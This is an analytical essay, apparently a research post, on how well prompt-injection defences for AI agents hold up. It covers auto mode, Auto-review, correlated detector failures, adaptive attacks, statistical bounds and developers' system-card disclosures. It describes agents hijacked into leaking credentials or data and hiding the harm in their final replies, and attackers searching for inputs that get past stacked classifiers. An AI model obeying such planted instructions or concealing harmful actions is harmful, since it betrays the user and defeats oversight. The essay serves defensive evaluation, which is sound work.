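An outside test has the same limitation. Anthropic commissioned Trajectory Labs to run 72 injection scenarios ten times each, and reported the results in its August 2026 announcement about auto mode. No attack succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode. But without safeguards, the average attack success rate was only 0.09%, or about two successes in 2,160 attempts, so the detectors had almost nothing to stop. The result for Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol is more informative about a detector. Attacks succeeded 19.03% of the time with full access and 5.83% with Auto-review, so Auto-review let through about 31% of the attacks that would otherwise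 have succeeded. OpenAI released a new version of Auto-review shortly before Anthropic published these figures.

### Shared causes of failure

In auto mode, a Claude model checks the actions of another Claude model, and related models may share weaknesses. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that errors were more correlated between models with the same developer or base architecture, and also between more accurate models. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) reports preliminary experiments on injection in which committees of model judges from one family reduced the attack success rate substantially less than mixed committees did.

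Buying a classifier from another company may not help much. Gorbett and colleagues had 15 open-weight models judge whether claims were true, using two methods to read the verdicts from the models' activations. With one method, pairing models from different families lowered the correlation between their errors from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With the other method, that share rose from 8.4% to 8.9%. Each model's own error rate also matters, so the benefit of using a different model can disappear if that model is less accurate.

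All these studies compare models doing the same job. An agent and its action classifier do different jobs with different inputs, so it remains a conjecture that being related makes them fail on the same attacks.

Similar training data is a better-supported cause of shared failures, at least among detectors. *Confidently Wrong* (Biswas, 2026) tested Protect AI's detector and both sizes of Prompt Guard 2. All three missed planted instructions that changed an assistant's behaviour without adding harmful content, scoring them close to zero. *Send a SCOUT First* (2026) found that detectors' misses were similarly concentrated in one category of disguised attacks, although their errors were not identical. A second text classifier can therefore catch some attacks that the first misses, but probably fewer than its own miss rate suggests.

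There is less evidence that training data makes detectors and trained refusals miss the same attacks. *Defenses Against Prompt Attacks Learn Surface Heuristics* (2026) found that both kinds of defence had learned to react to superficial features of the text. But it showed this with harmless inputs that the defences rejected, so the result is evidence of shared false alarms.

Biswas also tested whether detectors tend to miss the same attacks that models fall for, by giving the planted instructions to two small Qwen models. The attacks that the detectors missed worked about as often as the ones they caught, as expected if the failures are independent. But neither model had any defence against injection, so the result doesn't apply to trained refusal. Even with independent failures, the combination wasn't safe, because the detectors missed most of the attacks that worked.

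Warnings share a cause of failure with the agent's model, because they work only if the model follows them. How often an injection defeats both the model and the warning is unknown. *AgentShield* (2026) tested Spotlighting, which also relies on the model to treat marked text with suspicion. With it, the attack success rate fell from 1.8% to 0.2% on Llama 3.3, stayed at 7.2% on DeepSeek-V3, and rose from 10.0% to 13.3% on GPT-4o-mini.

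Layers that all rely on one model can still be worth combining. In *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026), a combination of such defences did not stop all leaks of secret data across 5,000 attacks, but its worst leak had a severity score of 0.10. Each defence alone had a worst leak of at least 0.9. An output filter in ordinary application code allowed no leaks in 15,000 attacks.

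Anthropic's argument is weakest against attacks that lead to ordinary-looking actions, because hiding the planted text from the classifier doesn't help it recognise that the action is unauthorised. When Yang and colleagues tested classifiers on ambiguous requests, none of the three products blocked unauthorised actions at a significantly different rate from authorised ones. In *The Stochastic Deputy* (2026), current Claude and GPT-5.6 models refused all 56 blatant injections. When the test used a plausible business request, some models declined, but all 26 attempts by the others succeeded. The paper argues that no detector can settle such cases, because a legitimate user might make the same request.

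There is good evidence that action classifiers miss ordinary-looking actions. It is still a conjecture that injections that get past a probe and a trained model tend to produce such actions, though attackers have a reason to choose actions that avoid notice.

Dependence between layers can also work in the defender's favour. AgentShield is a detector that flags calls to decoy tools, use of fake credentials and forbidden values in tool calls. It caught 117 of the 129 attacks that succeeded against GPT-4o-mini (90.7%), but only 25.8% to 36.5% of all attempts, because there is usually no suspicious action to detect when the model ignores an injection. If a model obeys 10% of attacks, multiplying by the detector's miss rate on all attempts, about 70%, would suggest that 7% of attacks get past both layers. Using its 9.3% miss rate on successful attacks instead gives just under 1%.

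### Testers and auto mode on the same commands

Anthropic measured the overlap between two safeguards, human approval and auto mode, in a study of 1,053 paid testers. A research vendor recruited the testers for a coding study in a purpose-built environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, one permission request displayed a clearly dangerous command, which would not run even if the tester approved it. Anthropic then checked whether auto mode blocked the same commands.

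Anthropic published the totals and the number of commands that only one of the two stopped. The remaining figures follow by subtraction.

| | Auto mode blocked | Auto mode allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The testers missed 86.4% of the commands and auto mode missed 11.0%. If they had failed independently, both would have missed about 100:

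910 × 116 / 1,053 ≈ 100

The actual number missed by both testers and auto mode was 110, and it could not have exceeded 116, the total that auto mode missed. Auto mode missed 12% of the commands that testers approved but only 4% of those they refused, so the two tended to miss the same ones, though the correlation is only about 0.09. Anthropic doesn't say how many different commands it used, so a few unusual ones could account for much of the overlap.

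How much each safeguard adds depends heavily on which one is already in place. Human review alone lets 910 dangerous commands through, and adding auto mode stops 800 of them. Auto mode alone lets 116 through, and adding human review stops only six of those. Reviewers would have stopped about 16 if they had caught auto mode's misses at the same rate as dangerous commands in general.

This pair consists of people and an action classifier, not a model and a detector, and the study inserted the dangerous commands itself, so no injection had to hijack an agent first. The count therefore doesn't test Anthropic's claim about the probe and the classifier. It also combines decisions made separately about the same commands, whereas people who knew that auto mode had already approved a command might check it less carefully.

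A model's own refusals can mask a detector's failure in a similar way. In *0%, 45%, or 99%*, Zhang, Guan and colleagues (2026) gave a model 100 harmful requests as images and tested it behind different detectors. With a detector that could read images, the system refused all 100, and the detector accounted for 99 of those refusals. With a text-only detector, the system still refused 91, but the detector blocked none of them. The overall results looked similar even though the second system had only one working layer.

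### Attackers who search for the overlap

Correlations measured on a fixed set of attacks may not hold against an adaptive attacker, who looks for inputs that every layer misses and may need only one. Even if only 0.5% of the attacks in a test set get past both layers, an attacker who can keep trying may find attacks like those and then use nothing else.

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 published defences against attackers who adapted to each one, using automated attacks and a contest with more than 500 human participants. The original evaluations had reported attack success rates near zero for most of the defences, but the new attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them.

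Three of the defences relied on training. The success rate of attacks on *Meta-SecAlign* in AgentDojo rose from 2% with fixed attacks to 96% with adaptive ones. Attacks on *StruQ* and Circuit Breakers, a defence against jailbreaks, succeeded in every case tested. Among the detectors, attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against Protect AI's detector, Prompt Guard and Google's Model Armor, and 71% of the time against PIGuard. On a selected group of scenarios, the automated search succeeded in 69%, while the human contestants collectively succeeded in all of them.

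In the detector tests, an attack had to get past the detector and also hijack the model behind it, so the results are evidence about whether the two layers fail independently. The attackers found text that did both. Many successful injections were not obviously harmful, so the detectors could not have flagged them without raising more false alarms. Nasr and colleagues conclude that stacking more filters doesn't solve the problem, and say their attacks worked even against several guardrails combined. They still consider detectors useful for blocking unsophisticated attacks.

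The attackers had advantages that outsiders often lack, including the detectors' confidence scores and a lot of computing power. Nasr and colleagues also tested the defences mainly one at a time, and none of the 12 was an action classifier that isn't given outside content. Their results refute the idea that low miss rates on fixed attacks can be multiplied to estimate how often layered defences will fail, but they don't show how a combination like auto mode would perform.

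*Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) compared the strongest fixed and adaptive attacks on a range of defences. On one small model, the average success rate was 21.7% for fixed attacks and 41.8% for adaptive ones. On another, the average was 11.5 percentage points higher for adaptive attacks. These differences are large, though much smaller than those Nasr and colleagues found with different attacks and models.

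Better training can also narrow the gap, as the *SecOPD* results showed. Peng and colleagues also ran a simpler adaptive attack, which succeeded against *Meta-SecAlign* only 5.5% of the time, compared with 94.0% for their strongest one. A defence that withstands a weak adaptive attack may therefore still fail against a stronger one. In *RAISED*, the adaptive attacker mostly found no successful injection to learn from, and the researchers declined to count this as evidence of robustness.

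Newer models remain vulnerable to attackers with enough resources. *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (2026) used Gemini 4 Argon to attack a range of models. Gemini 4 Argon was also the most resistant target, withstanding 87% of attacks when the attacker could make 150 queries, but only 66% at the largest budget. A smaller test reused 80 scenarios from *The Attacker Moves Second* against Gemini Flash 3.6, with the defences that Google's cloud service runs around the model. A weaker attacker succeeded in six of the 80 within 25 queries.

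Defences that check actions have had less testing of this kind. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) sets out a protocol for testing them against attackers who know the policy, but leaves open whether they will hold up better than earlier defences did. *AgentShield* offers some early evidence that they can. Its researchers wrote 48 attacks to evade their detector, some assuming full knowledge of how it worked. The detector caught all 43 successful attacks on GPT-4o-mini, but missed five of 17 on Llama 3.3 and two of 24 on DeepSeek-V3. The researchers have not yet tested it against automatically optimised attacks.

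## Estimating the miss rate that remains

In some recent tests with every layer switched on, no attack succeeded. The true miss rate could be zero, or it could be low and the tests happened not to produce a miss. The highest rate consistent with that result depends on how many attacks the testers attempted and how much those attempts differed.

### No successes in 720 attempts

In the Trajectory Labs evaluation, all 720 attempts (72 scenarios, ten runs each) failed against each of three Claude models in auto mode. Anthropic had no access to the scenarios. In real use, a successful attack would have caused irreversible harm, such as a leak of sensitive data or financial fraud. Claude Code and Codex both used browser tools built by Trajectory Labs, so the safeguards in the developers' own browser extensions were not tested.

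Against GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, 42 attempts succeeded with Auto-review and 137 with full access. According to Anthropic's August 2026 announcement, the injections came from a search against Claude Opus 4.7, which was not in the test. This could have biased the comparison in either direction. Attacks tuned on one Claude model may work better on other Claude models than on GPT-5.6, but Anthropic may also have trained its later models on weaknesses it had found in Opus 4.7.

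A result of zero still allows an upper limit on the true rate. If each attempt independently succeeds with probability p, the chance that all n attempts fail is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which that chance drops to 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p ≈ 3 / n

If the true rate were above 3/n, a test of n independent attempts would produce no successes less than 5% of the time. Statisticians call this the rule of three, and the 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3.0. To support a claim that a rate is below 0.1%, a tester needs about 3,000 independent attempts without a success.

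For 720 attempts, the bound is about 0.4%. But ten runs of one scenario give less evidence about how an agent handles injections in general than runs of ten different scenarios would. If all ten runs always had the same outcome, the test would contain only 72 independent results, and the bound would be 3/72, or about 4%. The 0.4% bound is fair for further runs of the same 72 scenarios. For new scenarios of the same kind, the bound is between 0.4% and 4%, depending on how strongly successes cluster within scenarios, which cannot be measured from a test without successes. Pooling the three Claude models raises the number of attempts to 2,160, but they still cover only 72 scenarios.

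The gap is also tenfold or larger in other tests where no attack succeeded. The last row assumes 40 scenarios, which is consistent with the percentages in that system card and matches the number of scenarios in later ones.

| Test | Attempts | Scenarios | Bound from attempts | Bound from scenarios |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trajectory Labs, each Claude model in auto mode | 720 | 72 | 0.4% | 4% |
| Browser, July 2026, Opus 5 in auto mode | 1,290 | 129 | 0.2% | 2% |
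| Browser, September 2026, Fable 5.1 in auto mode | 1,100 | 110 | 0.3% | 3% |
| Coding, February 2026, Opus 4.6 without safeguards | 8,000 | 40 | 0.04% | 7% |

These bounds apply to the model and its detectors together. In the Trajectory Labs test, only about two attacks would have succeeded without auto mode. A detector that missed three quarters of attacks would still have about a 6% chance of stopping both.

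The July browser test of Mythos 5 is much better evidence about the detectors. About 383 attempts succeeded without safeguards and none with auto mode, so by the rule of three, auto mode's conditional miss rate is below about 0.8%. Anthropic reported that those successes came from 71 scenarios, so the limit is about 4% when counted by scenario.

### Small samples and wide ranges

When some attacks do get through, the estimate needs a limit on each side. A 95% confidence interval is a range calculated by a method that would include the true rate in 95% of repeated tests. For a measured rate p from n independent cases, a rough version is:

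interval = p ± 1.96 × √[p(1 − p) / n]

Auto mode's action classifier missed 17% of 52 real overeager actions, probably nine of them. A rough formula for the 95% confidence interval puts the true miss rate between 7% and 28%. The Wilson interval, which is more reliable with so few cases, puts it between 9% and 30%.

The classifier missed 5.7% of the 1,000 synthetic exfiltration attempts, for which the same method gives a range of 4.4% to 7.3%. The range is narrow because the sample is large, but it assumes the attempts are independent. If a generator produced many variations on a few ideas, the uncertainty is greater.

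Readers can't always recover the counts from the published percentages. Anthropic reports that the classifier's first stage missed 6.6% of the same 52 actions, but three misses would be 5.8% and four would be 7.7%. The figure may be an average over several runs, since a language model can classify the same action differently each time. Three or four misses would give a range of roughly 2% to 18%, which overlaps the range for the two stages together. The second stage can only add misses, but the number it adds is uncertain from these samples.

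For GPT-5.6 Sol with Auto-review, the interval is 4.3% to 7.8% if all 720 attempts are independent, and about 2% to 14% if only the scenarios are independent. The wider range overlaps the Claude models' scenario-based range of zero to about 4%. Every model faced the same scenarios, so the comparison is somewhat more reliable than the overlap suggests, but Anthropic's announcement doesn't include the number of scenarios that produced Sol's 42 failures.

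Small counts can also hide a real change. In its February 2026 system card for Opus 4.6, Anthropic compared old and updated safeguards on 389 browser scenarios, with ten attempts in each. For Opus 4.6, attacks succeeded in one scenario with the old safeguards and three with the updated ones. The confidence intervals, 0.05% to 1.4% and 0.3% to 2.2%, overlap heavily. The count also rose from four to six for Opus 4.5 and from six to eight for Sonnet 4.5.

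None of these increases is individually distinguishable from chance. All three point the same way, though, plausibly because the updated safeguards had a false alarm rate 15 times lower in real traffic, and a detector that flags less will usually miss slightly more.

### When the attacker can try again

A per-attempt rate understates the danger from an attacker who can keep trying. If attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is:

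1 − (1 − p)^k

Gray Swan's Indirect Prompt Injection benchmark can be used to check this formula, because it reports the chance that an attacker succeeds within 1, 10 and 15 attempts. The July version had 1,130 attacks across 28 scenarios in coding, general tool use and graphical interfaces, an average of about 40 attacks per scenario.

On this benchmark, the success rate against Opus 5 was 0.2% for one attempt and 2.0% within 15 attempts, while the formula predicts about 3% for 15. Rounding may explain much of that gap, since a true single-attempt rate of 0.15% would give 2.2%. Rounding can't explain the gap for GPT-5.6 Sol, where the success rate rose from 3.1% to 20.0% but the formula predicts 38%.

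The formula's estimate is too high because it assumes that attacks are equally likely to succeed in every scenario. Suppose attacks on Sol succeeded 15.5% of the time in one scenario out of five and never in the rest, which still averages 3.1%. After 15 attempts, the attacker would have broken nearly all of the weak scenarios and none of the others, or about 18% of the total, close to the measured 20.0%. Repeated successes in a scenario the attacker has already broken raise the per-attempt rate but not the share of scenarios broken.

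The correct calculation applies the formula to each scenario's own rate, p_i, and then takes the average:

share of scenarios broken = average of [1 − (1 − p_i)^k]

The result cannot exceed the simple formula's, and the gap grows as successes become more concentrated. The table compares the simple formula with results measured without injection detectors. For Shade, the one-attempt rate is an average over all 200 attempts per scenario.

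| Test and model | One attempt | Attempts allowed | Formula | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gray Swan benchmark, July, Opus 5 | 0.2% | 15 | 3% | 2.0% |
| Gray Swan benchmark, July, GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.1% | 15 | 38% | 20.0% |
| Gray Swan benchmark, September, Fable 5 | 0.6% | 15 | 9% | 6.5% |
| Shade, coding, July, Opus 5 | 0.56% | 200 | 67% | 32.5% |
| Shade, graphical interface, July, Opus 5 | 0.54% | 200 | 66% | 7.1% |
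| Shade, graphical interface, July, Opus 4.8 | 7.14% | 200 | over 99% | 50% |

The graphical-interface test of Opus 5 is the extreme case. The average success rate of 0.54% is a poor guide to any single scenario, because all 15 successes were in one of the 14, where 7.5% of attempts worked. An attacker facing one of the other 13 might try 200 times without success, while one who found the weak scenario would have about a 69% chance of succeeding within 15 attempts.

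Misses can also cluster by type of work. Anthropic reported in September that attackers given up to 15 attempts on the benchmark succeeded against Fable 5.1 in 4.1% of cases with graphical interfaces, 0.3% in coding and none in tool use. The overall figure of 1.0% therefore understates the risk for a company whose agents operate graphical interfaces.

The September version of the benchmark had nine more scenarios and 670 more attacks. The rates for Opus 5 rose to 0.4% for one attempt and 4.8% within 15, but they now included fallbacks to Opus 4.8, so the increase doesn't show that the model became weaker.

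### Opus 4.6 over 200 attempts

Anthropic's system card for Opus 4.6 gave attack success rates for one attempt and for 200, so the effect of repeated attempts can be compared with and without detectors. The detectors were classifiers that warned the model about suspected injections. These results are for Shade, with extended reasoning on.

| Test and model | One attempt, safeguards off → on | Within 200 attempts, safeguards off → on |
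|---|---|---|
| Graphical interface, Opus 4.6 | 17.8% → 9.7% | 78.6% → 57.1% |
| Graphical interface, Opus 4.5 | 28.0% → 17.3% | 78.6% → 64.3% |
| Graphical interface, Sonnet 4.5 | 41.8% → 25.2% | 92.9% → 85.7% |
| Coding, Opus 4.6 | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% |
| Coding, Opus 4.5 | 0.3% → 0.1% | 10.0% → 7.5% |
| Coding, Sonnet 4.5 | 18.3% → 1.6% | 70.0% → 25.0% |

The safeguards looked less effective when the attacker had more attempts. For Opus 4.6 in a graphical interface, they cut the attacker's success rate by 46% for a single attempt but by only 27% over 200 attempts. For Sonnet 4.5 in coding, they stopped more than nine in ten of the individual attacks that would otherwise have succeeded, but a persistent attacker still succeeded in a quarter of the scenarios.

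The safeguards still have some use against persistent attackers. Halving the success rate in a weak scenario roughly doubles the number of attempts an attacker needs on average, and each extra attempt is another chance for someone to notice. The 200-attempt figure doesn't reflect those extra attempts, because it counts a scenario as broken whether the attacker succeeded on the second attempt or the last.

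Whether the newer model, Opus 4.6, was safer than Opus 4.5 also depends on the measure. Without safeguards, Opus 4.6 was clearly harder to hijack on a single attempt in a graphical interface, but within 200 attempts the two were hijacked at the same rate.

### The contest behind the benchmark

The benchmark grew out of a public contest that Gray Swan ran with government institutes and several AI developers. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports that 464 participants attacked 13 models over three weeks for $40,000 in prizes. Of the contest's 41 scenarios, 18 involved general tools, 15 coding and eight graphical interfaces. The benchmark that Anthropic later reported used new scenarios built on this design.

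In each scenario, the participant controlled one piece of outside content, such as an email or a comment in a code repository. To succeed in most scenarios, the attack had to make the agent carry out a specified harmful action and hide in its final reply that anything was wrong. A program checked the action, and a language model scored the reply from 0 to 10 on up to three criteria. The attack passed only if every score was above 7. In one scenario, the attack had to make an agent checking for urgent mail mark a message about an important contract deadline as read and leave it out of its summary.

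After removing duplicates, Dziemian and colleagues counted 271,588 attempts, of which 8,648 (3.2%) succeeded. The success rate ranged from 0.5% against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% against Gemini 2.5 Pro. The range was much wider when counted by scenario, with participants breaking Opus 4.5 in 13 of 37 scenarios and Gemini 2.5 Pro in all 37.

The 3.2% success rate depends on what counts as an attempt. Participants could see the agent's response before deciding whether to submit an attack for judging, and they submitted only 67,634. The success rate among submissions was 12.8%. Both rates are correct, but a participant who tried ten drafts and submitted the best one made ten attempts by the first method and one by the second.

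The requirement to hide the attack also lowers the success rate, although a user who learns of a theft from the agent's final reply has still lost the data. Gemini 2.5 Pro carried out the harmful action in about 16% of attempts, and its reply met the other criteria in about 53% of those cases, which gives the 8.5% success rate. Opus 4.5's reply met them in only 23.7% of such cases, so it probably carried out the harmful action in about 2% of attempts, four times its published success rate.

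Dziemian and colleagues give narrow confidence intervals, such as 4.68% to 4.96% for tool use, which appear to be calculated as if each attempt were independent. But participants reused attacks that worked, and one family of nearly identical attacks succeeded in 21 scenarios and on nine models. Only 18 scenarios involved general tools, so the rate in a new one is much less certain than the interval suggests.

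The researchers also reran 2,679 successful attacks on all the models, and many failed the second time even on the model they had originally beaten. On the Claude and GPT models, at least half worked again. One run per attack is enough to estimate an average over thousands of attacks, but not to show which ones an attacker could rely on.

A benchmark's attack success rate also depends partly on which models its attacks had already beaten. Against Opus 4.5, 0.5% of all contest attempts succeeded, but 2.5% of the rerun attacks did, because each of those had already beaten at least one model. The 44 attacks that had beaten Opus 4.5 succeeded 44% to 81% of the time against the other models.

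### From a test rate to real attacks

A company that wants to know how many thefts to expect needs two numbers:

expected thefts = planted instructions the agents read × residual rate

Suppose a company's agents read 40 planted instructions a day. About one attack a week would succeed at a residual rate of 0.4%, and about 11 a week at 4%. Both rates are compatible with the Trajectory Labs result. If the agents read only 40 planted instructions a year, even the higher rate would mean fewer than two successful attacks a year. A test can't measure how many planted instructions a company's agents read, and the company can count only the ones it notices.

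The second number depends on the attacker. In an early version of Gray Swan's graphical-interface test, attacks on Opus 4.5 with extended reasoning had a 0% success rate. After Gray Swan built a stronger attacker, the success rate against the same model was 28.0% for one attempt and 78.6% within 200 attempts. The rule of three does not account for this increase, because its bound covers only more attacks of the kind already tested.

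Measured attack success rates for a single model can differ by a factor of more than 100. Anthropic's system card for Sonnet 5 describes a one-week contest with cash prizes, which Gray Swan ran on 11 new scenarios. Without injection safeguards, Opus 4.8 had an attack success rate of 0.19% in that contest, 0.5% on the Gray Swan benchmark, about 7% in both Shade tests and 31.5% in Anthropic's July browser test. The attackers, scenarios and scoring all differed, so none of these is the model's true rate.

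Even the ranking of models can change from one test to another. In OpenAI's own results for hidden attacks, GPT-5.6 Sol was slightly easier to hijack than the cheaper Terra and Luna. But on the July Gray Swan benchmark, attackers given 15 attempts succeeded 20.0% of the time against Sol, 30.4% against Terra and 43.9% against Luna.

Anthropic expects attacks to succeed less often in real use than in its Shade tests, where the attacker has advantages that real attackers usually lack. Dziemian and colleagues similarly call their rates an upper bound for single-turn attacks, since participants in their contest could read the whole conversation and knew exactly which action to aim for. These are good reasons to expect ordinary attackers to do worse than the testers. A more skilled attacker might still do better, as might one who spreads an attack over several turns, which the contest did not allow.

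Counting incidents in real use avoids artificial scenarios, but it misses thefts that nobody notices. If a company finds two thefts and normally notices a quarter of them, the true number is closer to eight. But the company can't work out what fraction it notices from the thefts it has found. By the contest's criteria, about half of the harmful actions by Gemini 2.5 Pro came with a final reply that would have left the user unaware of them.

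Anthropic's closest published evidence from real use comes from Claude Code sessions in May and June 2026. A model graded the harm in sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, from users who had agreed to share their data. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. This favours auto mode, although the two groups of users may have been doing different work. The figures are not rates for all sessions, because unflagged sessions were left out, and they cover every kind of harm, including an agent's own mistakes.

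Grading errors matter more as the true attack success rate falls. If a grader wrongly counts 0.3% of failed attacks as successes, a true rate of 0.2% becomes a measured rate of about 0.5%. If the grader instead missed a tenth of the real successes, the measured rate would fall only to 0.18%. Anthropic and Gray Swan corrected grading errors in an older benchmark, Agent Red Teaming, and the corrections changed previously published figures.

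Keeping a test secret from the developer can make such problems harder to find. On the corrected version of that benchmark, attackers given 100 attempts succeeded 21.7% of the time against Opus 4.6 with extended reasoning and 14.8% without it, the reverse of the pattern in earlier Claude models. Anthropic could not trace the cause because it had no access to the scenarios or the model's outputs. A developer that has the records, as Anthropic did for its September browser test, can check each recorded success by hand. This removes attacks the grader wrongly counted as successes, but it does not find successful attacks among the roughly one thousand attempts the grader marked as failures.

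## What developers publish about attacks that still succeed

Outsiders can't inspect a developer's test records, so they have to judge the remaining risk from what the company publishes. Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta report injection results for named models. Meta's *Muse Spark 1.1 Evaluation Report* (2026), for example, covers the model behind its Meta AI assistant. SecurityWeek reported a comparison between two generations of Google's Gemini. Microsoft has described its defences by type, and its LLMail-Inject contest produced attack data for a simulated email assistant rather than a product.

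The table compares these disclosures. The OpenAI column is based on TechRepublic's account of the August update to the GPT-5.6 system card. "None" means the document omits the figure, and a dash means it is unconfirmed whether the detail was published.

| | Anthropic, Fable 5.1 | OpenAI, GPT-5.6 | Meta, Muse Spark 1.1 | Google, Gemini 2.5 | Microsoft, LLMail-Inject |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Date | September 2026 | August 2026 | July 2026 | 2025 | 2025 |
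| Uses covered | Coding, tool use, graphical interfaces, browsers | Several agent environments, averaged | Coding, simulated errands, other tool use | Email | Email |
| Safeguards | Off and on in most tests | — | Off | — | On |
| Most attempts per scenario | 10, 15 or 200 | — | 5 or 100 | — | — |
| Attacks | Adaptive attacker for coding and interfaces, fixed attacks elsewhere | Include those of GPT-Red, a trained attacker | Adaptive in Meta's tests, fixed in Gray Swan's | Adaptive | Adaptive |
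| Who ran the tests | Gray Swan and Anthropic | OpenAI | Meta and Gray Swan | Google DeepMind | Microsoft, with public contestants |
| Confidence intervals | None | — | In an appendix | — | — |
| Detectors' false alarm rate | None | — | None, as no detector ran | — | — |

Neither Anthropic nor Meta publishes a separate attack success rate for connectors, the links through which an agent reaches a user's real mail, calendar or files. Both test such tools in simulation, but a company that wants to deploy the inbox agent has to infer the agent's risk from a broader average.

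Anthropic discloses the most about its safeguards, so its omissions are easy to miss. Its September card includes margins of error for questions about elections (Mythos 5.1 scored 99.67%, plus or minus 0.66 points), but not in the injection tables. Readers can partly make up for this using the numbers of attempts and scenarios in the card, but they cannot work out how often the input probe flags harmless tool results.

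The September results may also be out of date already, because Anthropic announced a successor to Fable 5.1 on November 9 in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). The new system card, which Mowshowitz (2026) reviewed in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, again has a section on prompt injection.

### Meta's summary and its hardest test

Near the front of its report, Meta says that single injection attempts against Muse Spark 1.1 succeeded 0.7% of the time on AgentDojo and 0.3% of the time on Agent Red Teaming, an older benchmark from Gray Swan. Taken alone, these figures suggest that injections hardly ever work on the model.

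The body of the report includes a harder test, SWE-PI, which Meta built for coding agents. An attacker plants instructions in the files of a software project and succeeds if the agent sends out a decoy credential. The attacker can revise the instructions after a failure. In one part of the test, a bare-bones agent does 21 simple, handwritten tasks, and in the other, a full coding agent called OpenCode does 50 tasks from real Python projects.

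The table gives the attack success rate for one attempt and for the largest number of attempts allowed. Muse Spark 1.1 had no system-level defences in any of these tests.

| Model | AgentDojo, 1 → 5 attempts | SWE-PI, simple tasks, 1 → 5 | SWE-PI, real projects, 1 → 5 | Agent Red Teaming, 1 → 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Muse Spark 1.1 | 0.7% → 2.5% | 0% → 0% | 24.2% → 68.2% | 0.3% → 23.8% |
| GPT-5.5 | 1.2% → 3.7% | 0.8% → 2.8% | 51.5% → 97.7% | 0.8% → 30.8% |
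| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.5% → 1.8% | 0% → 0% | 1.5% → 8.3% | 0.1% → 9.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 3.2% → 9.8% | 9.9% → 20.6% | 91.9% → 99.5% | 1.0% → 45.5% |

Muse Spark 1.1 and Opus 4.8 both had a perfect record on the simple tasks. On real projects, Opus 4.8 still resisted most attacks, while Muse Spark 1.1 gave up the credential in about a quarter of single attempts and two thirds of cases within five attempts. The results on simple tasks were therefore a poor guide to how either model would do in realistic work. Meta draws attention to where the attacks on real projects were placed, which was in documentation that coding agents routinely consult. But the two parts of the test also differ in their tasks and in the software around the model, so the results don't show which difference was responsible.

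Meta regards the SWE-PI rates as an upper limit on the risk, because the attacker is strong and nothing protects the model. It also acknowledges that it ran each attack only once, although the same attack can fail in one run and work in the next. The larger gap for an outside developer is that Meta publishes no injection results with its safeguards on. It says it is developing defences that include an injection detector and checks on actions, but gives no figure for how much they would reduce the 24.2% rate.

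In an email scenario, an automated attacker with no access to the model's internals succeeded 99.8% of the time against Gemini 2.0 and 53.6% of the time against Gemini 2.5, according to Google figures reported by SecurityWeek. Google DeepMind (2025) credits training on simulated injections with lowering the attack success rate and reports no significant loss of performance on normal tasks.

Google's rate of 53.6% is not directly comparable with the 3.2% that Meta measured for Gemini 3.1 Pro on AgentDojo, because the two tests measure different things. Google's *How we estimate the risk from prompt injection attacks on AI systems* explains that the company makes its attacks as strong as possible, because weak ones reveal little about how vulnerable a system is. Each injection also has to extract private information from many different conversations that the attacker has not seen. That is harder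 than provoking just any bad response, so a success in Google's test is more serious than a success in many others.

### Why the headline figures don't line up

Some developers publish robustness scores, where higher is better, instead of attack success rates. VentureBeat noted in early 2026 that OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.2 gave scores on injection benchmarks but did not report attack success rates by type of agent. A score of 0.95 means a 5% attack success rate only if each test item is a single attempt that either succeeds or fails. If each item allows ten attempts, the remaining 5% is a share of scenarios, not of attempts. If a grader gives partial marks, readers can't calculate an attack success rate from the score.

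OpenAI's newer figures for GPT-5.6 are attack success rates, which is an improvement. But TechRepublic cautions that they come from attempts in OpenAI's own test environments and don't measure the probability of a breach in a real product.

Tests with the same name can also differ substantially. Meta's 2025 tests of LlamaFirewall used AgentDojo's fixed attacks, but in its report on Muse Spark 1.1, Meta replaced them with an attacker that revises its injections. Comparing the two AgentDojo results therefore means comparing different attackers as well as different models.

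Comparisons between companies have further problems. A rival's public service may include safeguards the tester can't see, as in Gray Swan's comparison of Claude with other models. The settings can also differ. When Gray Swan ran Agent Red Teaming for Meta, it gave GPT-5.5 a lower reasoning setting than Meta used in its own tests. Meta acknowledges that GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 might both have resisted more attacks with more reasoning.

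In Anthropic's September comparison, Gray Swan did not test Qwen 3.8 on graphical interfaces, where Fable 5.1 was most vulnerable. If Qwen has the same weakness, its overall attack success rate understates its risk.

A model's place in a ranking also depends on whether contestants could attack it. Gray Swan builds its Indirect Prompt Injection benchmark from attacks submitted to public contests, which people write with particular models in mind. The targeted models tend to do worse than models released later. Anthropic therefore leaves out any model that contestants attacked. This makes the comparison fairer, but it also removes some older models, so readers see less of the trend over time.

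Developers also replace tests that have become too easy. In the September card, the attack success rate against Sonnet 5 in coding was 0.3% with the original Shade attacker, which left almost no room to measure progress. With its stronger replacement, the rate was 19.47%. Readers of the next few system cards could easily mistake the change of attacker for a decline in the models' resistance to attack.

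Anthropic rightly argues that tests should be harder because fixed sets of known attacks "can provide a false sense of security". The warning also applies to Anthropic's own best results, since the browser tests of auto mode replayed fixed attacks.

### Who commissions the tests

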